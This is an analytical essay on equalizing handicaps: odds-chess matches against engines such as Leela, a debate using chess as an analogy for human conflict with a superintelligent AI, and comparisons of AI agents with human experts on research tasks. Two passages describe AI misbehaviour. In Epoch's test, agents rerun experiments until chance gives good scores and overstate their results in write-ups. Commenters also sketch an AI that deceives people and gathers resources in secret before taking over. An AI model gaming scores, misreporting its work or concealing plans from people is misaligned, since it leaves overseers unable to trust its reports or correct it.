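In April 2020 David Smerdon, a semi-retired Australian grandmaster, played six games against Komodo, the reigning computer world champion. Komodo started every game without a knight, and Smerdon won 5–1. The time limit was 15 minutes plus 10 seconds per move, according to Doggers in *Smerdon Beats Komodo 5-1 With Knight Odds*.

In *Knight Slays Dragon*, Smerdon put Komodo's rating advantage over him at 900 points, enough to score over 99% in even games. Starting without a knight, Komodo scored 17% over six games, which corresponds to a 280-point rating deficit, so the knight was worth about 1,180 Elo points in this match. That estimate is imprecise because the match was so short. The 95% interval for Smerdon's win rate runs from 36% to over 99%, which puts the knight's value anywhere between about 800 and 1,850 points.

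Smerdon lost the first game after blundering away his extra piece in the opening. He then exchanged pieces whenever he could, even if it meant losing a pawn or two. On the second day he chose the Stonewall Dutch, an opening in which Black's pawns block the centre and leave little room for tactics. He concluded that his best strategy was always to simplify, even when another move was objectively stronger.

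Exchanging pieces helps the side that is ahead because it increases that side's relative lead. On the usual scale (queen 9, rook 5, bishop and knight 3, pawn 1), a player with an extra knight starts with 39 points against 36, an 8% advantage. Once the queens and rooks are gone, the player has 20 points against 17, an 18% advantage.

Three quarters of the people surveyed before the match expected Komodo to win, and hardly anyone predicted a close score. Smerdon suspects that most people based their forecast on only one of the two advantages, the rating or the knight. Larry Kaufman, who estimated the shogi handicaps and is a chess grandmaster on the Komodo team, concluded that a full knight was too much to give a grandmaster at this speed. He suggested asking for a pawn in return next time.

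### Programs trained to play from behind

An ordinary chess engine, like an ordinary Go program, looks for the move that does best against the best replies, which works poorly in a lost position. In *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match* (2024), Kaufman discusses a lost position where the defender can either give up a rook or allow a brilliant checkmate. Allowing the checkmate is the better practical choice, since the attacker has no particular reason to look for it and even a grandmaster might miss it.

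Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is an open-source program that learned chess by playing against itself. Volunteers have built versions of it that play with missing pieces on the chess server Lichess. Kaufman writes in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that for the first year these versions relied on *contempt*, a setting that makes the program treat its opponent as weaker and avoid exchanges. This worked well for a missing knight but less so for larger handicaps. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) explains that when both bishops were missing, the network "seemed to hallucinate them back into existence" and neglected the weaknesses their absence caused.

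The volunteers then trained new networks for odds play. In the training games, a Leela network starts without a piece against a network that imitates human players. The two never swap colours, so the new network learns to play a piece down with one colour and to predict human moves with the other. Because training began from a strong existing network, 100,000 to 500,000 games were enough.

Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, set out to fix a remaining flaw in the search itself. Leela searches by adding positions to a tree one at a time. At the opponent's turns, it increasingly explores the replies that turn out best for the opponent. With enough search it finds the refutation of every trick, so it stops playing tricks, even those no human would refute.

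Joshi's version counts visits at each of the opponent's turns and freezes the proportions once the count reaches a limit N. From then on, it chooses replies at random, with

P(reply) = (visits to that reply when the count reached N) / N.

Suppose N is 10 and the refutation of a trap has received 3 of the first 10 visits. However long the search continues, it gives the opponent a 30% chance of finding the refutation. Leela's own moves still benefit fully from the longer search. KataGo's handicap mode similarly assumes an opponent who looks less far ahead.

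Joshi tested both kinds of search without a queen against a fixed opponent:

| Positions searched per move | Ordinary search wins | Search-contempt wins |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With ordinary search, searching more positions eventually made Leela worse at odds play. If these percentages count draws as half, the new search added about 160 Elo points at 800 positions and about 450 at 20,000. Joshi reports a gain of around 150 Elo points against humans online.

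### One knight, several readings

These changes make it possible to compare several programs that all gave the same handicap, a single knight.

| Human player | Date | Program | Time limit | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Smerdon | April 2020 | Komodo | 15+10 | 5 of 6 (83%) |
| David Navara | March 2024 | Leela, ordinary network with contempt | 5+3 to 3+1 | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| Awonder Liang | December 2024 | Leela, odds network | 3+2 and slower | 4.5 of 14 (32%) |
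| Joel Benjamin | January 2025 | Leela, odds network | 60+30 | 4.5 of 8 (56%) |
| Fabiano Caruana | January 2025 | Leela, odds network | 3+2 | 0.5 of 9 (6%) |
| Hikaru Nakamura | May 2025 | Leela, odds network and search-contempt | 3+2 | 2 of 16 (12.5%) |

Navara and Liang make the best comparison because their ratings were almost identical. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025), Navara scored 4.5 out of 6 at 3+2 and Liang scored 2 out of 10. These results differ by about 430 Elo points, but with so few games the margin of error is more than 300 points either way. Better hardware probably doesn't explain the difference, since Navara's opponent already ran on four high-end graphics cards.

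Before Leela's match against David Navara, Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* estimated Leela's knight-odds strength in blitz at about 2700 on the international (FIDE) scale. At that rating, Leela should have scored about even against Navara, who was rated 2688, but it scored 30%. Navara's preparation accounts for some of the shortfall. Sadler (2024), in *GM David Navara*, writes that Navara had played through more than 250 of Leela's games and settled on five principles, such as exchanging queens and keeping the position quiet. The estimate was also based mostly on games against weaker players, as the developers warned.

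Benjamin, a former US champion rated 2473, played at a much longer time limit. Kaufman reports in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025) that Benjamin won the first two games, lost one and drew five. After the first day the organizers raised Leela's search limit from 20,000 to 30,000 positions per move, so the eight games were not all played against the same configuration. Leela did poorly without its queenside knight but scored evenly without its kingside one, so "knight odds" covers two slightly different handicaps.

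Nakamura won his first game against LeelaKnightOdds but later lost ten in a row. Kaufman notes in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (2025) that he still did better than his peers. Other players in the world's top 50 had scored 4% in 80 games against the same version, without winning any.

In even games, all of these programs would beat any human almost every time. At knight odds their strength differs by hundreds of rating points, largely because of networks and search methods made for playing at a disadvantage. Kaufman (2025) says in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that the odds versions are far better at odds play than any normal engine, at least against programs trained on human games.

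These matches show that the Elo value of a handicap depends on which program gives it. An extra knight helps the human less when the program plays well a knight down. The equalizing handicap therefore measures a mix of general strength and skill at playing from behind, and a result such as Smerdon's gives only a lower limit on what a better-adapted program could concede.

### Rook odds in Jerusalem

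Most of these matches were short and fast. On 29 November 2025 Leela played a longer series of slow games against 19 players at a chess club in Jerusalem. The humans had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move and could win prize money. Leela moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once on a home computer. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* gives the results for the 31 games in which Leela started without a rook.

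| Opponents | Games | Leela won | Drawn | Leela lost | Leela's performance rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 31 | 18 | 8 | 5 | 2321 |
| Titled players | 17 | 9 | 5 | 3 | 2417 |

A performance rating is the rating at which a player would be expected to get the observed score. Leela scored 22 points from 31 games against opponents with an average rating of 2166, which gives it a performance rating of 2321, 155 points above their average. Because Leela got this score without a rook, 2321 is also an estimate of its break-even rating, the rating at which a player should score half against it with that handicap. The 95% interval is roughly 2220 to 2460.

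The humans had little room for error, as measured by Lichess accuracy, which compares a player's moves with an engine's choices. None won with an accuracy below 97%, and some lost with 90% to 92%. Leela typically reduced its deficit gradually until one serious mistake by its opponent made the game close, and then won through smaller mistakes. The five human winners simplified into winning endgames.

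Leela's performance rating was higher against stronger players. Subtracting the titled players' games leaves 14 games against opponents with an average rating of about 2020, in which Leela scored 75%, a performance rating of about 2210. On the Elo curve, a player rated 2210 would be expected to score 39% against the titled players, who averaged about 2290, but Leela scored 68%.

Kaufman attributes this to early draws. Leela is configured for an opponent strong enough to score 50% at the given odds, so if the opening goes well for the human, Leela often allows a draw by repetition. Weaker players accept, which earns them half a point that the Elo formula doesn't predict. Stronger players play on, and many lose.

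Underrated players could also explain the pattern. Twelve of the 17 players at rook odds were between 12 and 23 years old, and young players are often better than their ratings. If the most underrated ones were mainly in the lower group, Leela's performance against that group would look too low. Chance could also explain much of the pattern, since the standard error of the 200-point difference is more than 100 points. But Kaufman says the odds versions of Leela normally show this pattern.

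Pablo Ignacio Restrepo, an amateur with a Lichess blitz rating of 2082, took the drawing strategy further. In the discussion Kaufman started about Nakamura's matches, Restrepo described playing 14 games against Leela at rook odds with a 3+2 time control. He locked the position with a wall of pawns, then moved his king back and forth until Leela repeated moves. He drew five games and lost the rest, scoring 18%. Nakamura had scored 32% at the same odds and speed, with two wins and five draws in 14 games.

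Kaufman's break-even rating for rook odds in blitz was around 3000 on Lichess. Against an opponent with that rating, the Elo formula would give Restrepo an expected score of less than 1%. A break-even rating predicts who will score about 50% against the engine, but predictions based on it can be badly wrong for players rated far from it.

### The value of a slower clock

Leela took only a second or two per move whatever the time limit, so a slower clock helped only the human. Extra time is therefore a second handicap, and the Leela Chess Zero developers suggested using it for fine adjustment. If a player wins at knight odds in slow games and loses in fast ones, there should be a "fair time control" in between.

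Navara's match came close to a test of this idea. After easily winning both games at 5+3, he chose to shorten the games to give Leela more of a chance. He then scored 75% at 3+2 and got half a point from two games at 3+1.

Kaufman used rook odds to estimate how much the clock matters. Since February 2025, grandmasters in the world's top 50 had played 59 blitz games, mostly at 3+2, in which Leela started without a rook. Leela won 39, drew 11 and lost 9, for a performance rating of 2909. Its rating in the classical games in Jerusalem was 2321, almost 600 points lower. The difference in quality between blitz and classical play is usually estimated at around 500 points, so Kaufman concluded that odds games increase the difference.

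The extra 100 points may not be real. The blitz opponents had an average rating of 2714, about 550 points above the Jerusalem field, and Leela's performance tends to rise with the strength of its opponents. If only the titled players in Jerusalem are counted, the gap is 2909 − 2417 = 492 points, almost exactly the usual estimate. To measure the effect of the clock properly, the same players would need to play at both speeds.

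Smaller changes in the time limit also matter. Kaufman first suggested that knight odds would be about balanced for Nakamura at 10+5. Another forum member pointed out that Nakamura's 12.5% score implied a deficit of 338 Elo points, so more than tripling the time would have to be worth that much. Kaufman agreed that about 200 was more realistic, but thought Nakamura had resigned some games too early because he cared only about getting a second win.

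### Break-even ratings

After the Jerusalem event, Kaufman estimated Leela's strength in classical games at about 2400 when giving rook odds, the level of an international master (the title below grandmaster), and 2600 when giving knight odds, the level of a strong grandmaster. The knight-odds estimate has less support because Leela played only two such games in Jerusalem. It won both, one against the top-rated player, who was rated 2463. The estimates for other speeds use different rating scales and come from different versions of the program.

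| Handicap | Time limit | Break-even rating | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 90+30 | 2600 | FIDE |
| Rook | 90+30 | 2400 | FIDE |
| Two knights | 90+30 | 2000 | FIDE |
| Knight | 5+3 | 3200 | Lichess blitz |
| Rook | 5+3 | 3050 | Lichess blitz |
| Queen | 5+3 | 2550 | Lichess blitz |
| Queen | 1+0 | 3350 | Lichess bullet |

The 5+3 figures are Kaufman's from March 2025, which a commenter quoted in *When do brains beat brawn in chess*. Magnus Carlsen, the top human player, was rated 3131 on that scale, so he would have been expected to lose a 5+3 match at knight odds. For classical games, Kaufman adds about 100 points to the required rating if the time limit is cut to 45+30, and another 100 if the pieces start on randomly chosen squares, which makes memorized openings useless.

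The table also shows the relative values of the pieces. A rook is worth 200 points more than a knight in the classical estimates and 150 more in the blitz ones. Nakamura's two matches suggest a difference of about 210, though he had the extra advantage of playing White in eight of the rook-odds games. The gap is small because a rook in the corner does little early on. Counting the pawn in front of the kingside bishop as 1, Kaufman now values a missing knight at 3, a bishop at 3.5, a rook at 4 and a queen at 8. He regards the usual values as correct only for endgames.

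By December 2025 the odds versions had played a million games on Lichess, but players choose their own handicaps and opponents, which can bias a direct measurement. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* sorts these games by handicap, time limit and the human's rating. One group of results has a spike because a single user played more than a thousand games. The author also fitted logistic curves and took their midpoints as break-even ratings, but thinks these ratings are too high by perhaps a couple of hundred points. Too few strong players had tried the smaller handicaps, so the author had to extrapolate.

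Kaufman attracted stronger players in early 2026 by offering $300 to the first titled player to win more games than they lost in a run of 30 against a version of Leela. Leela started without its queen, and the human started without a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games against strong players, most of them played with three minutes per player and no increment (3+0). Kaufman then allowed a one-second increment per move (3+1). More than 400 games later, only Jeffery Xiong, who is rated over 2700 in blitz, had succeeded, with a total score of 20–14.

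Leela's performance rating in the same 3+1 games was 2582 on the FIDE blitz scale, 2860 on Lichess's and 3036 on Chess.com's. Experience also mattered, because Xiong had a losing score on his first day and said that earlier fast games at full queen odds had helped.

### An amateur against Stockfish

These results bear on a well-known argument about advanced AI. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, compared a fight between humanity and an AI smarter than any human to a chess game between an amateur and a grandmaster, which the amateur can't expect to win. The blogger titotal replied in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* that the amateur can win with enough extra pieces, and tried to find out how many.

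titotal estimated their own international rating at about 1100. The opponent was Stockfish 14, an engine rated about 3549, running at the highest level Lichess offers. By the Elo formula, titotal's chance in an even game was about 1 in 1.3 million.

| Stockfish starts without | Result for titotal | Win rate | titotal's "equivalent Elo" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | 9 wins in 10 games | 90% | 3900 |
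| Two bishops | 2 wins in 4 games | 50% | 3549 |
| Rook | First win after about 50 games | 2% | 2750 |
| Knight | Lost every game | 0% | – |

The last column shows the rating a player would need to do equally well against Stockfish without a handicap. The rook figure is a little low, since the Elo formula gives about 2870 for a 2% score. titotal won by avoiding gross blunders and exchanging pieces at every opportunity, much as Smerdon had. Rook odds were surprisingly hard, and titotal explains the rook's low value at the start of the game the same way Kaufman does.

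By this calculation, the extra queen raised titotal's effective rating by 2,800 points. A queen can't be worth that much to an 1100-rated player in general. titotal quotes an estimate by Kaufman that a knight is worth around 1,000 points to an international master, 600 to a player rated 1800 and perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old. As a child, titotal often lost to their father, a strong club player, despite having an extra queen. The 2,800-point gain must therefore be largely due to the opponent being Stockfish.

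Commenters in *When do brains beat brawn in chess* gave two reasons why Stockfish plays poorly without its queen. Its developers tune it on normal chess, so it is poorly tuned for positions with a missing queen. It also assumes that its opponent will play as well as it does. For example, one commenter said that in lost endgames Stockfish's king often runs away to delay checkmate for as many moves as possible, which leaves the rest of its position undefended and makes the win easy for a beginner.

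Strong humans do much better than Stockfish when playing without a queen. Commenters said that two grandmasters, Nakamura and Aman Hambleton, gave up their queen early in every game of a Chess.com series and still reached ratings of 2500 and 2100. Hambleton got a pawn in return and usually displaced the opponent's king, so his handicap was slightly smaller than titotal's. *Just How Good Are Modern Chess Computers?* reports that its author, rated about 1300, beat Stockfish at queen odds but would expect to lose to Carlsen at the same odds.

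Leela's results confirmed the objection. One commenter, rated around 2100 in fast games on Lichess, had beaten Stockfish at rook odds on the first attempt but said that Leela "crushed" them without its queen. Leela's break-even rating at 5+3 is 2550, so it would presumably beat titotal in nearly every blitz game. In Joshi's table, changing only the assumptions about the opponent's replies raised the win rate at queen odds from 25% to 82%, which suggests that the two reasons matter separately.

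*To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* made an older version of the argument, valuing a pawn at about 200 Elo points. By that estimate, losing a queen should reduce AlphaZero, rated around 3500, to about 1500, and a 2500-rated grandmaster should reliably beat it. The Leela results put the break-even point at queen odds in 5+3 blitz between international ratings of 2300 and 2400. A grandmaster would still be the favourite, but the estimate of 1500 was about 850 points too low for a program trained to play without a queen.

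titotal's broader point survives, since even Leela loses if it gives up enough. A reader of *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* who had played perhaps 15 normal games of chess in their life tried it without both bishops and both knights. They won on about the ninth attempt. With only a queen and two rooks left, Leela had few ways to create complications, and late in the game the reader could check each of its possible moves for danger.

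### From extra pieces to extra resources

titotal's conclusion is that intelligence doesn't guarantee victory at every level of disadvantage. If people discovered a hostile AI early, it might be far more intelligent but depend on them for electricity and servers, while they had the world's armies on their side. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario* makes a similar claim about strategy games. It argues that delaying a superintelligent player's start by 30 seconds would probably let great human players win consistently, because thinking faster doesn't make the game run faster. This is a thought experiment, however, and Smerdon's match showed how unreliable such forecasts can be.

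Few people in this debate deny that a large enough advantage would decide a conflict, but they disagree about how large it would have to be and whether people would have it. titotal concedes that the chess results can't be used to work out that size. A queen is a 30% advantage in material, 39 points against 30, and nobody thinks that 30% more people would be enough against a superintelligent opponent. One critic in the comments therefore called the experiment uninformative. Another commenter replied that it could have come out differently, and that if Stockfish had kept winning despite an overwhelming disadvantage, this would have been evidence for Miles's view.

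A more fundamental objection is that in odds chess the organizer sets the material lead at the start, both sides can see it, and the game begins at once. Players can lose pieces but can add to their forces only by promoting a pawn, so exchanges favour the side that is ahead.

In a real conflict, the weaker side can wait. Commenters argued that an intelligent AI with few resources would cooperate, make alliances, deceive people and gather resources in secret, and would avoid an open fight until it could win one. A reader of titotal's post questioned the assumption that people would catch the AI early, arguing that detecting deception is itself a contest of intelligence, so the more capable the AI is, the smaller the human lead may be when the conflict starts.

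This objection seems right to me about measurement, whatever one thinks of the scenario, because an equalizing handicap is well defined only if someone can set the advantage independently of the players' skill.

Some differences between chess and a real contest with AI favour the human side. Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, point out that people would use every available tool, including other AI systems. In the matches against Leela, using an engine would have been cheating. They also argue that long-range planning has diminishing returns because the world is chaotic, so even a much better planner soon predicts events no better than a simple rule of thumb does.

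Other commenters expected the opposite, because intelligence is a bigger advantage in a game with more possibilities. A careful child can draw against any opponent at noughts and crosses. Chess has far more possibilities, and the real world has far more than chess. Speed could also matter more in a real conflict, where an AI wouldn't have to wait for its opponent to move as a chess program does.

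Both effects could be real, and odds chess can't show which is larger. Several commenters suggested that a better test would be StarCraft, a strategy game in which players gather resources, hide their armies and move at the same time. An experimenter could vary the starting resources as easily as titotal removed pieces, but would first have to train the program to play from a disadvantage.

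## Research tasks: AI agents and human experts with unequal time

In most research, as in golf but not chess, one competitor doesn't affect another's attempt. For example, a person and an AI agent (a language model that uses tools and works through many steps without help) can each try to make the same program faster. The natural handicap is time. Longer time limits helped humans against chess and Go programs, and an expert can likewise get eight hours for a task while the agent gets two.

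### Reading the ratio from two curves

Suppose a task has a score that can keep improving, such as the speed of a program. Experts and agents work on it separately, and the organizer records each side's best score after every hour. This gives two curves of average score against hours. The equalizing handicap at a given score is the ratio of the hours the two sides need to reach it. As in golf, equal averages don't guarantee that each side would win half the time, but comparing the recorded expert and agent attempts in pairs would test this.

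If each doubling of time adds a fixed number of points, the agent's score after t hours is a + b log₂ t and the human's is c + d log₂ t. Setting the scores equal gives

agent hours / human hours = 2^((c − a)/b) × (human hours)^(d/b − 1).

The ratio is constant only if b = d, meaning both sides gain equally from a doubling of time. In the following made-up example, the agent scores 40 points after one hour and gains 10 per doubling, while the human scores 20 and gains 20.

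| Human hours | Human score | Agent's score in the same time | Agent hours needed to match the human | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 50 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 60 | 60 | 4 | 1 |
| 8 | 80 | 70 | 16 | 2 |
| 32 | 120 | 90 | 256 | 8 |

The same agent is twice as fast as the human on a short time budget and eight times slower on a long one. If its score stopped rising at 90 points, no amount of extra time would let it match the human's score at 32 hours.

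RE-Bench, published in 2024 by METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, was the first clear case of such a crossing. It compared agents with human experts on AI research tasks, such as making a training algorithm more efficient, at time budgets of 2, 8 and 32 hours. The agents did better on short budgets and the experts on long ones. The ratio of agent hours to human hours needed for equal results must therefore have risen from below 1 to above 1, so no single ratio described the gap. METR (2026) reports the same pattern in PaperBench, a 2025 test of AI research skills.

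The curves can cross because an agent that beats a human on a budget of $1,000 won't necessarily gain twice as much if it is run twice. METR compares optimization to picking apples. An agent that can reach only the low branches strips them quickly, so a second run has nothing left to pick. The human is slower but can reach higher. METR doesn't expect this to last forever, and the curves may stop crossing if agents' returns no longer diminish faster than humans' do.

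### Anthropic's timed engineering test

Hume's *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* describes a test that the AI company Anthropic has given to more than 1,000 job applicants. Applicants must make a program run in as few clock cycles as possible on a simulated chip, and they may use AI tools. The time limit was originally four hours. By May 2025, more than half of the applicants would have done better by handing the whole test to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's models. Its successor, Claude Opus 4, then beat almost all of them within the time limit.

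Hume made the test harder and cut the limit to two hours. The next model, Claude Opus 4.5, passed in under an hour and then stopped, treating memory speed as a hard limit, as most humans do. When Hume told it what cycle count was achievable, it found the trick and matched the best two-hour human result, which came from someone who had used Claude 4 heavily.

| Model | Conditions | Clock cycles (fewer is better) |
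|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | Many hours in Anthropic's test harness | 2164 |
| Opus 4.5 | Casual session, about level with the best human in 2 hours | 1790 |
| Opus 4.5 | 2 hours in the harness | 1579 |
| Opus 4.5 | 11.5 hours in the harness | 1487 |
| Opus 4.5 | Many hours in an improved harness | 1363 |

Opus 4 did not match the best two-hour applicant even with "many hours", while Opus 4.5 did so in less than two. The equalizing ratio therefore fell from well above 1 (possibly infinite) to below 1. But the fastest human solution, written without a time limit, was still substantially better than anything Claude had managed by early 2026, and Anthropic had found no amount of time that let Opus 4.5 match it. Anthropic has since released much stronger models.

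A harness is the software that runs a model and gives it tools. Running Opus 4.5 for nearly six times as many hours in the same harness reduced its cycle count by 6%, and the improved harness reduced it by another 8%. An agent's curve therefore depends on both the model and its harness, much as Leela's results at knight odds depended on its search method.

Part of the agents' lead on short time budgets comes from reading speed. Hume says people typically spend half of the two hours understanding the problem before they start to optimize. Familiarity with the problem also matters. Hume's first idea for a replacement test was a known difficulty in moving data around a chip, and Opus 4.5 solved it when it had longer to think. Hume then wrote puzzles for a tiny, strange instruction set that resembled little in the model's training data. Opus 4.5 did worse on these than Hume's colleagues did.

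### An even point in dollars

In July 2026 METR defined an agent's *expenditure horizon* as the budget at which it makes as much progress as a human who spends the same amount. Neither side needs a handicap at that budget. The agent outperforms the human on smaller budgets but falls behind on larger ones.

METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible on eight graphics processors. Since May 2024, contributors have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under 2. To estimate the human labour involved, METR interviewed two leading contributors, who recalled spending 142 hours on six improvements totalling 9.8%, or about 14 hours per 1%. An AI judge's estimates for all the recent contributions, scaled up because they were too low for those six, gave about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR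 rounded to $2,500. The figure excludes earlier research that contributors drew on and their general thinking about the problem, which one of them put at around 500 hours over the year.

METR then gave six models up to $10,000 each, including the cost of experiments, over as long as five days. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but it disappeared when METR retested their solutions. Opus 4.8 achieved a real speedup of about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%. The horizons of the two better models depended heavily on the assumed cost of human work:

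| Human cost of a 1% speedup | Opus 4.8's horizon | GPT-5.5's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold change in the human cost changes Opus 4.8's horizon by a factor of 120. Agents find a few improvements early and then almost nothing, so a small change in the slope of the human line can greatly shift where it crosses the flat part of the agent's curve. The $14,400 figure exceeds the maximum spending on a run, so it appears to depend on the curve staying flat beyond that maximum.

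The speedup at the crossing varies less than the budget does. If each 1% speedup costs $2,500 of human work, the crossing comes at a budget of $3,300 and a speedup of 1.32%. At $10,000 per 1%, it comes at $14,400 and 1.44%. At the lowest human cost, however, the speedup at the crossing is only 0.12%. It seems safer to say that Opus 4.8 was worth about one typical human contribution than to say that it matched people with a budget of $3,300.

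Even this may be generous. The contest's maintainer would have accepted roughly 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and considered some of the rest too closely fitted to the contest's exact target. That leaves a speedup of about 0.9%, or $2,250 of human work at METR's main estimate. On the other hand, METR's harness encouraged the agents to run many wasteful experiments, and earlier agents had already contributed to the starting version, so some of the easiest improvements were already taken.

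### Inventing a method or finishing a calculation

Optimizing an existing program is only part of research. The research group Epoch AI tested whether agents could invent a training method as good as one that humans had recently published (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The human method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 each received 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time, and neither had seen SDPO.

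On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. It also slowed training, and when Owen and Bye compared scores at similar training times, the part that met the rules achieved only 15%. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance. Both agents repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced better scores, and their write-ups made the methods look more successful and original than they were.

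The agents therefore did not match the human authors, even with thousands of dollars of experiments. The equalizing budget for this task, if there is one, was larger than the one they had. More money might not have helped much, since newer models that had apparently memorized the SDPO paper still failed to match its result. But SDPO is a demanding standard because it is a published success, and many human projects of the same length presumably produce nothing comparable.

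A test in theoretical physics gave almost the opposite result. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from specialists. A world expert without AI could typically solve one in about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web access and a limit of eight hours on most problems, solved 49 of them for a total of $116, or $2.33 each. In a few cases where its answer had at first seemed wrong, the error turned out to be in the expert's solution.

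At METR's rate of $150 an hour, an expert's eight-hour day costs $1,200, about 500 times as much as Astra's average attempt. This isn't an equalizing ratio, because nobody reduced Astra's budget until its accuracy fell to that of an expert with a day to work, and the experts' times are estimates rather than timed attempts. With one run per problem, the 95% interval for Astra's true success rate extends down to about 89%. But the costs are so far apart that these limitations leave little doubt that Astra was cheaper.

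The two tests differ mainly in what they require. Chandra and colleagues call their problems "turn-the-crank" research, which extends an existing result using known techniques. Astra solved 46 of the 50 without web access, which suggests that it has memorized much of the relevant literature. Epoch's agents also had to come up with the idea and run noisy experiments to find out whether it worked. Chandra and colleagues say that current agents have poor taste in problems and rarely switch to a better question when the first proves too hard.

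The newsletter post *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out that benchmarks mostly contain narrow tasks with easily verified answers. Ordinary office work can also be hard to specify. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. An agent can therefore be hundreds of times cheaper than an expert at one stage of a project but unable to match the expert at another stage, whatever its budget.

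### Why the time horizon is not a handicap

The best-known measure that compares agents with people in hours is METR's *time horizon*. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which its success rate is 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. Skilled contractors attempt each task, and METR usually sets the task's length to the geometric mean of the times of their successful attempts. The agents then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a logistic curve to their success rates and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

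Researchers find an agent's time horizon by varying the difficulty of the tasks, without giving either side an advantage as a handicap in Go or chess does. An agent with a two-hour horizon is not even with people on two-hour tasks, because it fails about half of them, while the people whose times define those tasks all succeeded. The agent doesn't work for two hours either. When agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people. In the original study, according to the blog emptysqua.re, people had at most eight hours and the models had no time limit.

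The horizon has risen quickly, from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022 to 40 minutes for o1 in 2024 and 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in 2026 (Clark, 2026, *Automating AI Research*). METR warned in May 2026 that values above 16 hours were unreliable because its tasks were too short. In November it published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and some that call for judgment. In one task, models designed new tests of AI systems, none of which METR's staff considered useful.

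The human times are another source of error. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. If the human times were all off by as much as individual people differ from each other, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. The horizons' doubling rate changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The trend is therefore more trustworthy than any single value, so the horizons are more reliable for comparing agents with earlier agents than with people.

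### Hours, dollars and attempts

Hours are the right unit when there is a deadline. But how much an agent gets done in an hour depends on the speed of its provider and on how much it can do in parallel. In the NanoGPT runs, each agent had 32 graphics processors, while human contributors mostly experimented on one. How much a person gets done in an hour also varies. One of the physics problems took a co-author of the paper it was based on about a day, and Chandra and colleagues estimate that other qualified experts would have needed several days. METR's contractors also lack an employee's background knowledge, so METR's human times are probably too long for someone who knows the project.

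METR prefers dollars because a laboratory can spend the same money on researchers or on agents. A dollar total can also combine labour, computation and experiments, which matters because experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most NanoGPT runs. But prices change for reasons unrelated to skill. Running the open-weight model GLM 5.3 on two versions of the physics test would have cost $683 at list prices, but Chandra and colleagues paid $180 through a subscription. That discount would shrink the model's dollar handicap against a human expert by almost three quarters, even though its answers were the same.

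A third option is to count attempts and let the agent keep its best one. This works only if someone can tell which attempt is best. When scores are noisy, more attempts also produce more lucky scores, as the discarded NanoGPT results and Epoch's repeated runs show. Retesting the top-scoring attempt removes the luck but uses more resources.

Extra attempts can also help less than a success rate suggests. In METR's tests, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts could raise its success rate from about a half to about two thirds, but hardly any further unless it eventually solved tasks it had failed every time. If it had instead had an independent 50% chance on every try, four tries would have given it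 a 94% chance of at least one success.

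## Compute as the handicap between AI systems

An organizer can set the handicap between two AI systems exactly by letting the weaker one use more compute. If the match is even when the weaker system uses six times as much, the equalizing handicap is a compute ratio of six. Compute can also be adjusted in very small steps, unlike Go stones. Hours and dollars, which are used to compare AI agents with people, are imprecise because people differ and prices change.

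The clearest measurements come from Hex, a board game in which two players take turns placing tokens, each trying to connect their own two sides of the board. Jones (2021) chose Hex for *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* because board size controls how hard the game is. Jones trained about 200 agents on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 with AlphaZero, a method in which a neural network learns a game by playing against itself. The networks ranged from a single neuron to 8 layers of 1,024 neurons. Jones saved 2,800 copies at various stages of training and had each pair play 1,024 games, with each copy playing each colour in half of them.

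### Win rates in Hex

Jones set the rating of perfect play at zero, using a program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9. Weaker agents therefore have negative ratings. If C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training and b is the width of the board, the rating of the best agent at each level of compute is roughly

510 log₁₀ C − 430b − 4400.

The formula applies only where more compute improves play. An agent with too little compute plays no better than at random, and an agent that already plays perfectly can't improve.

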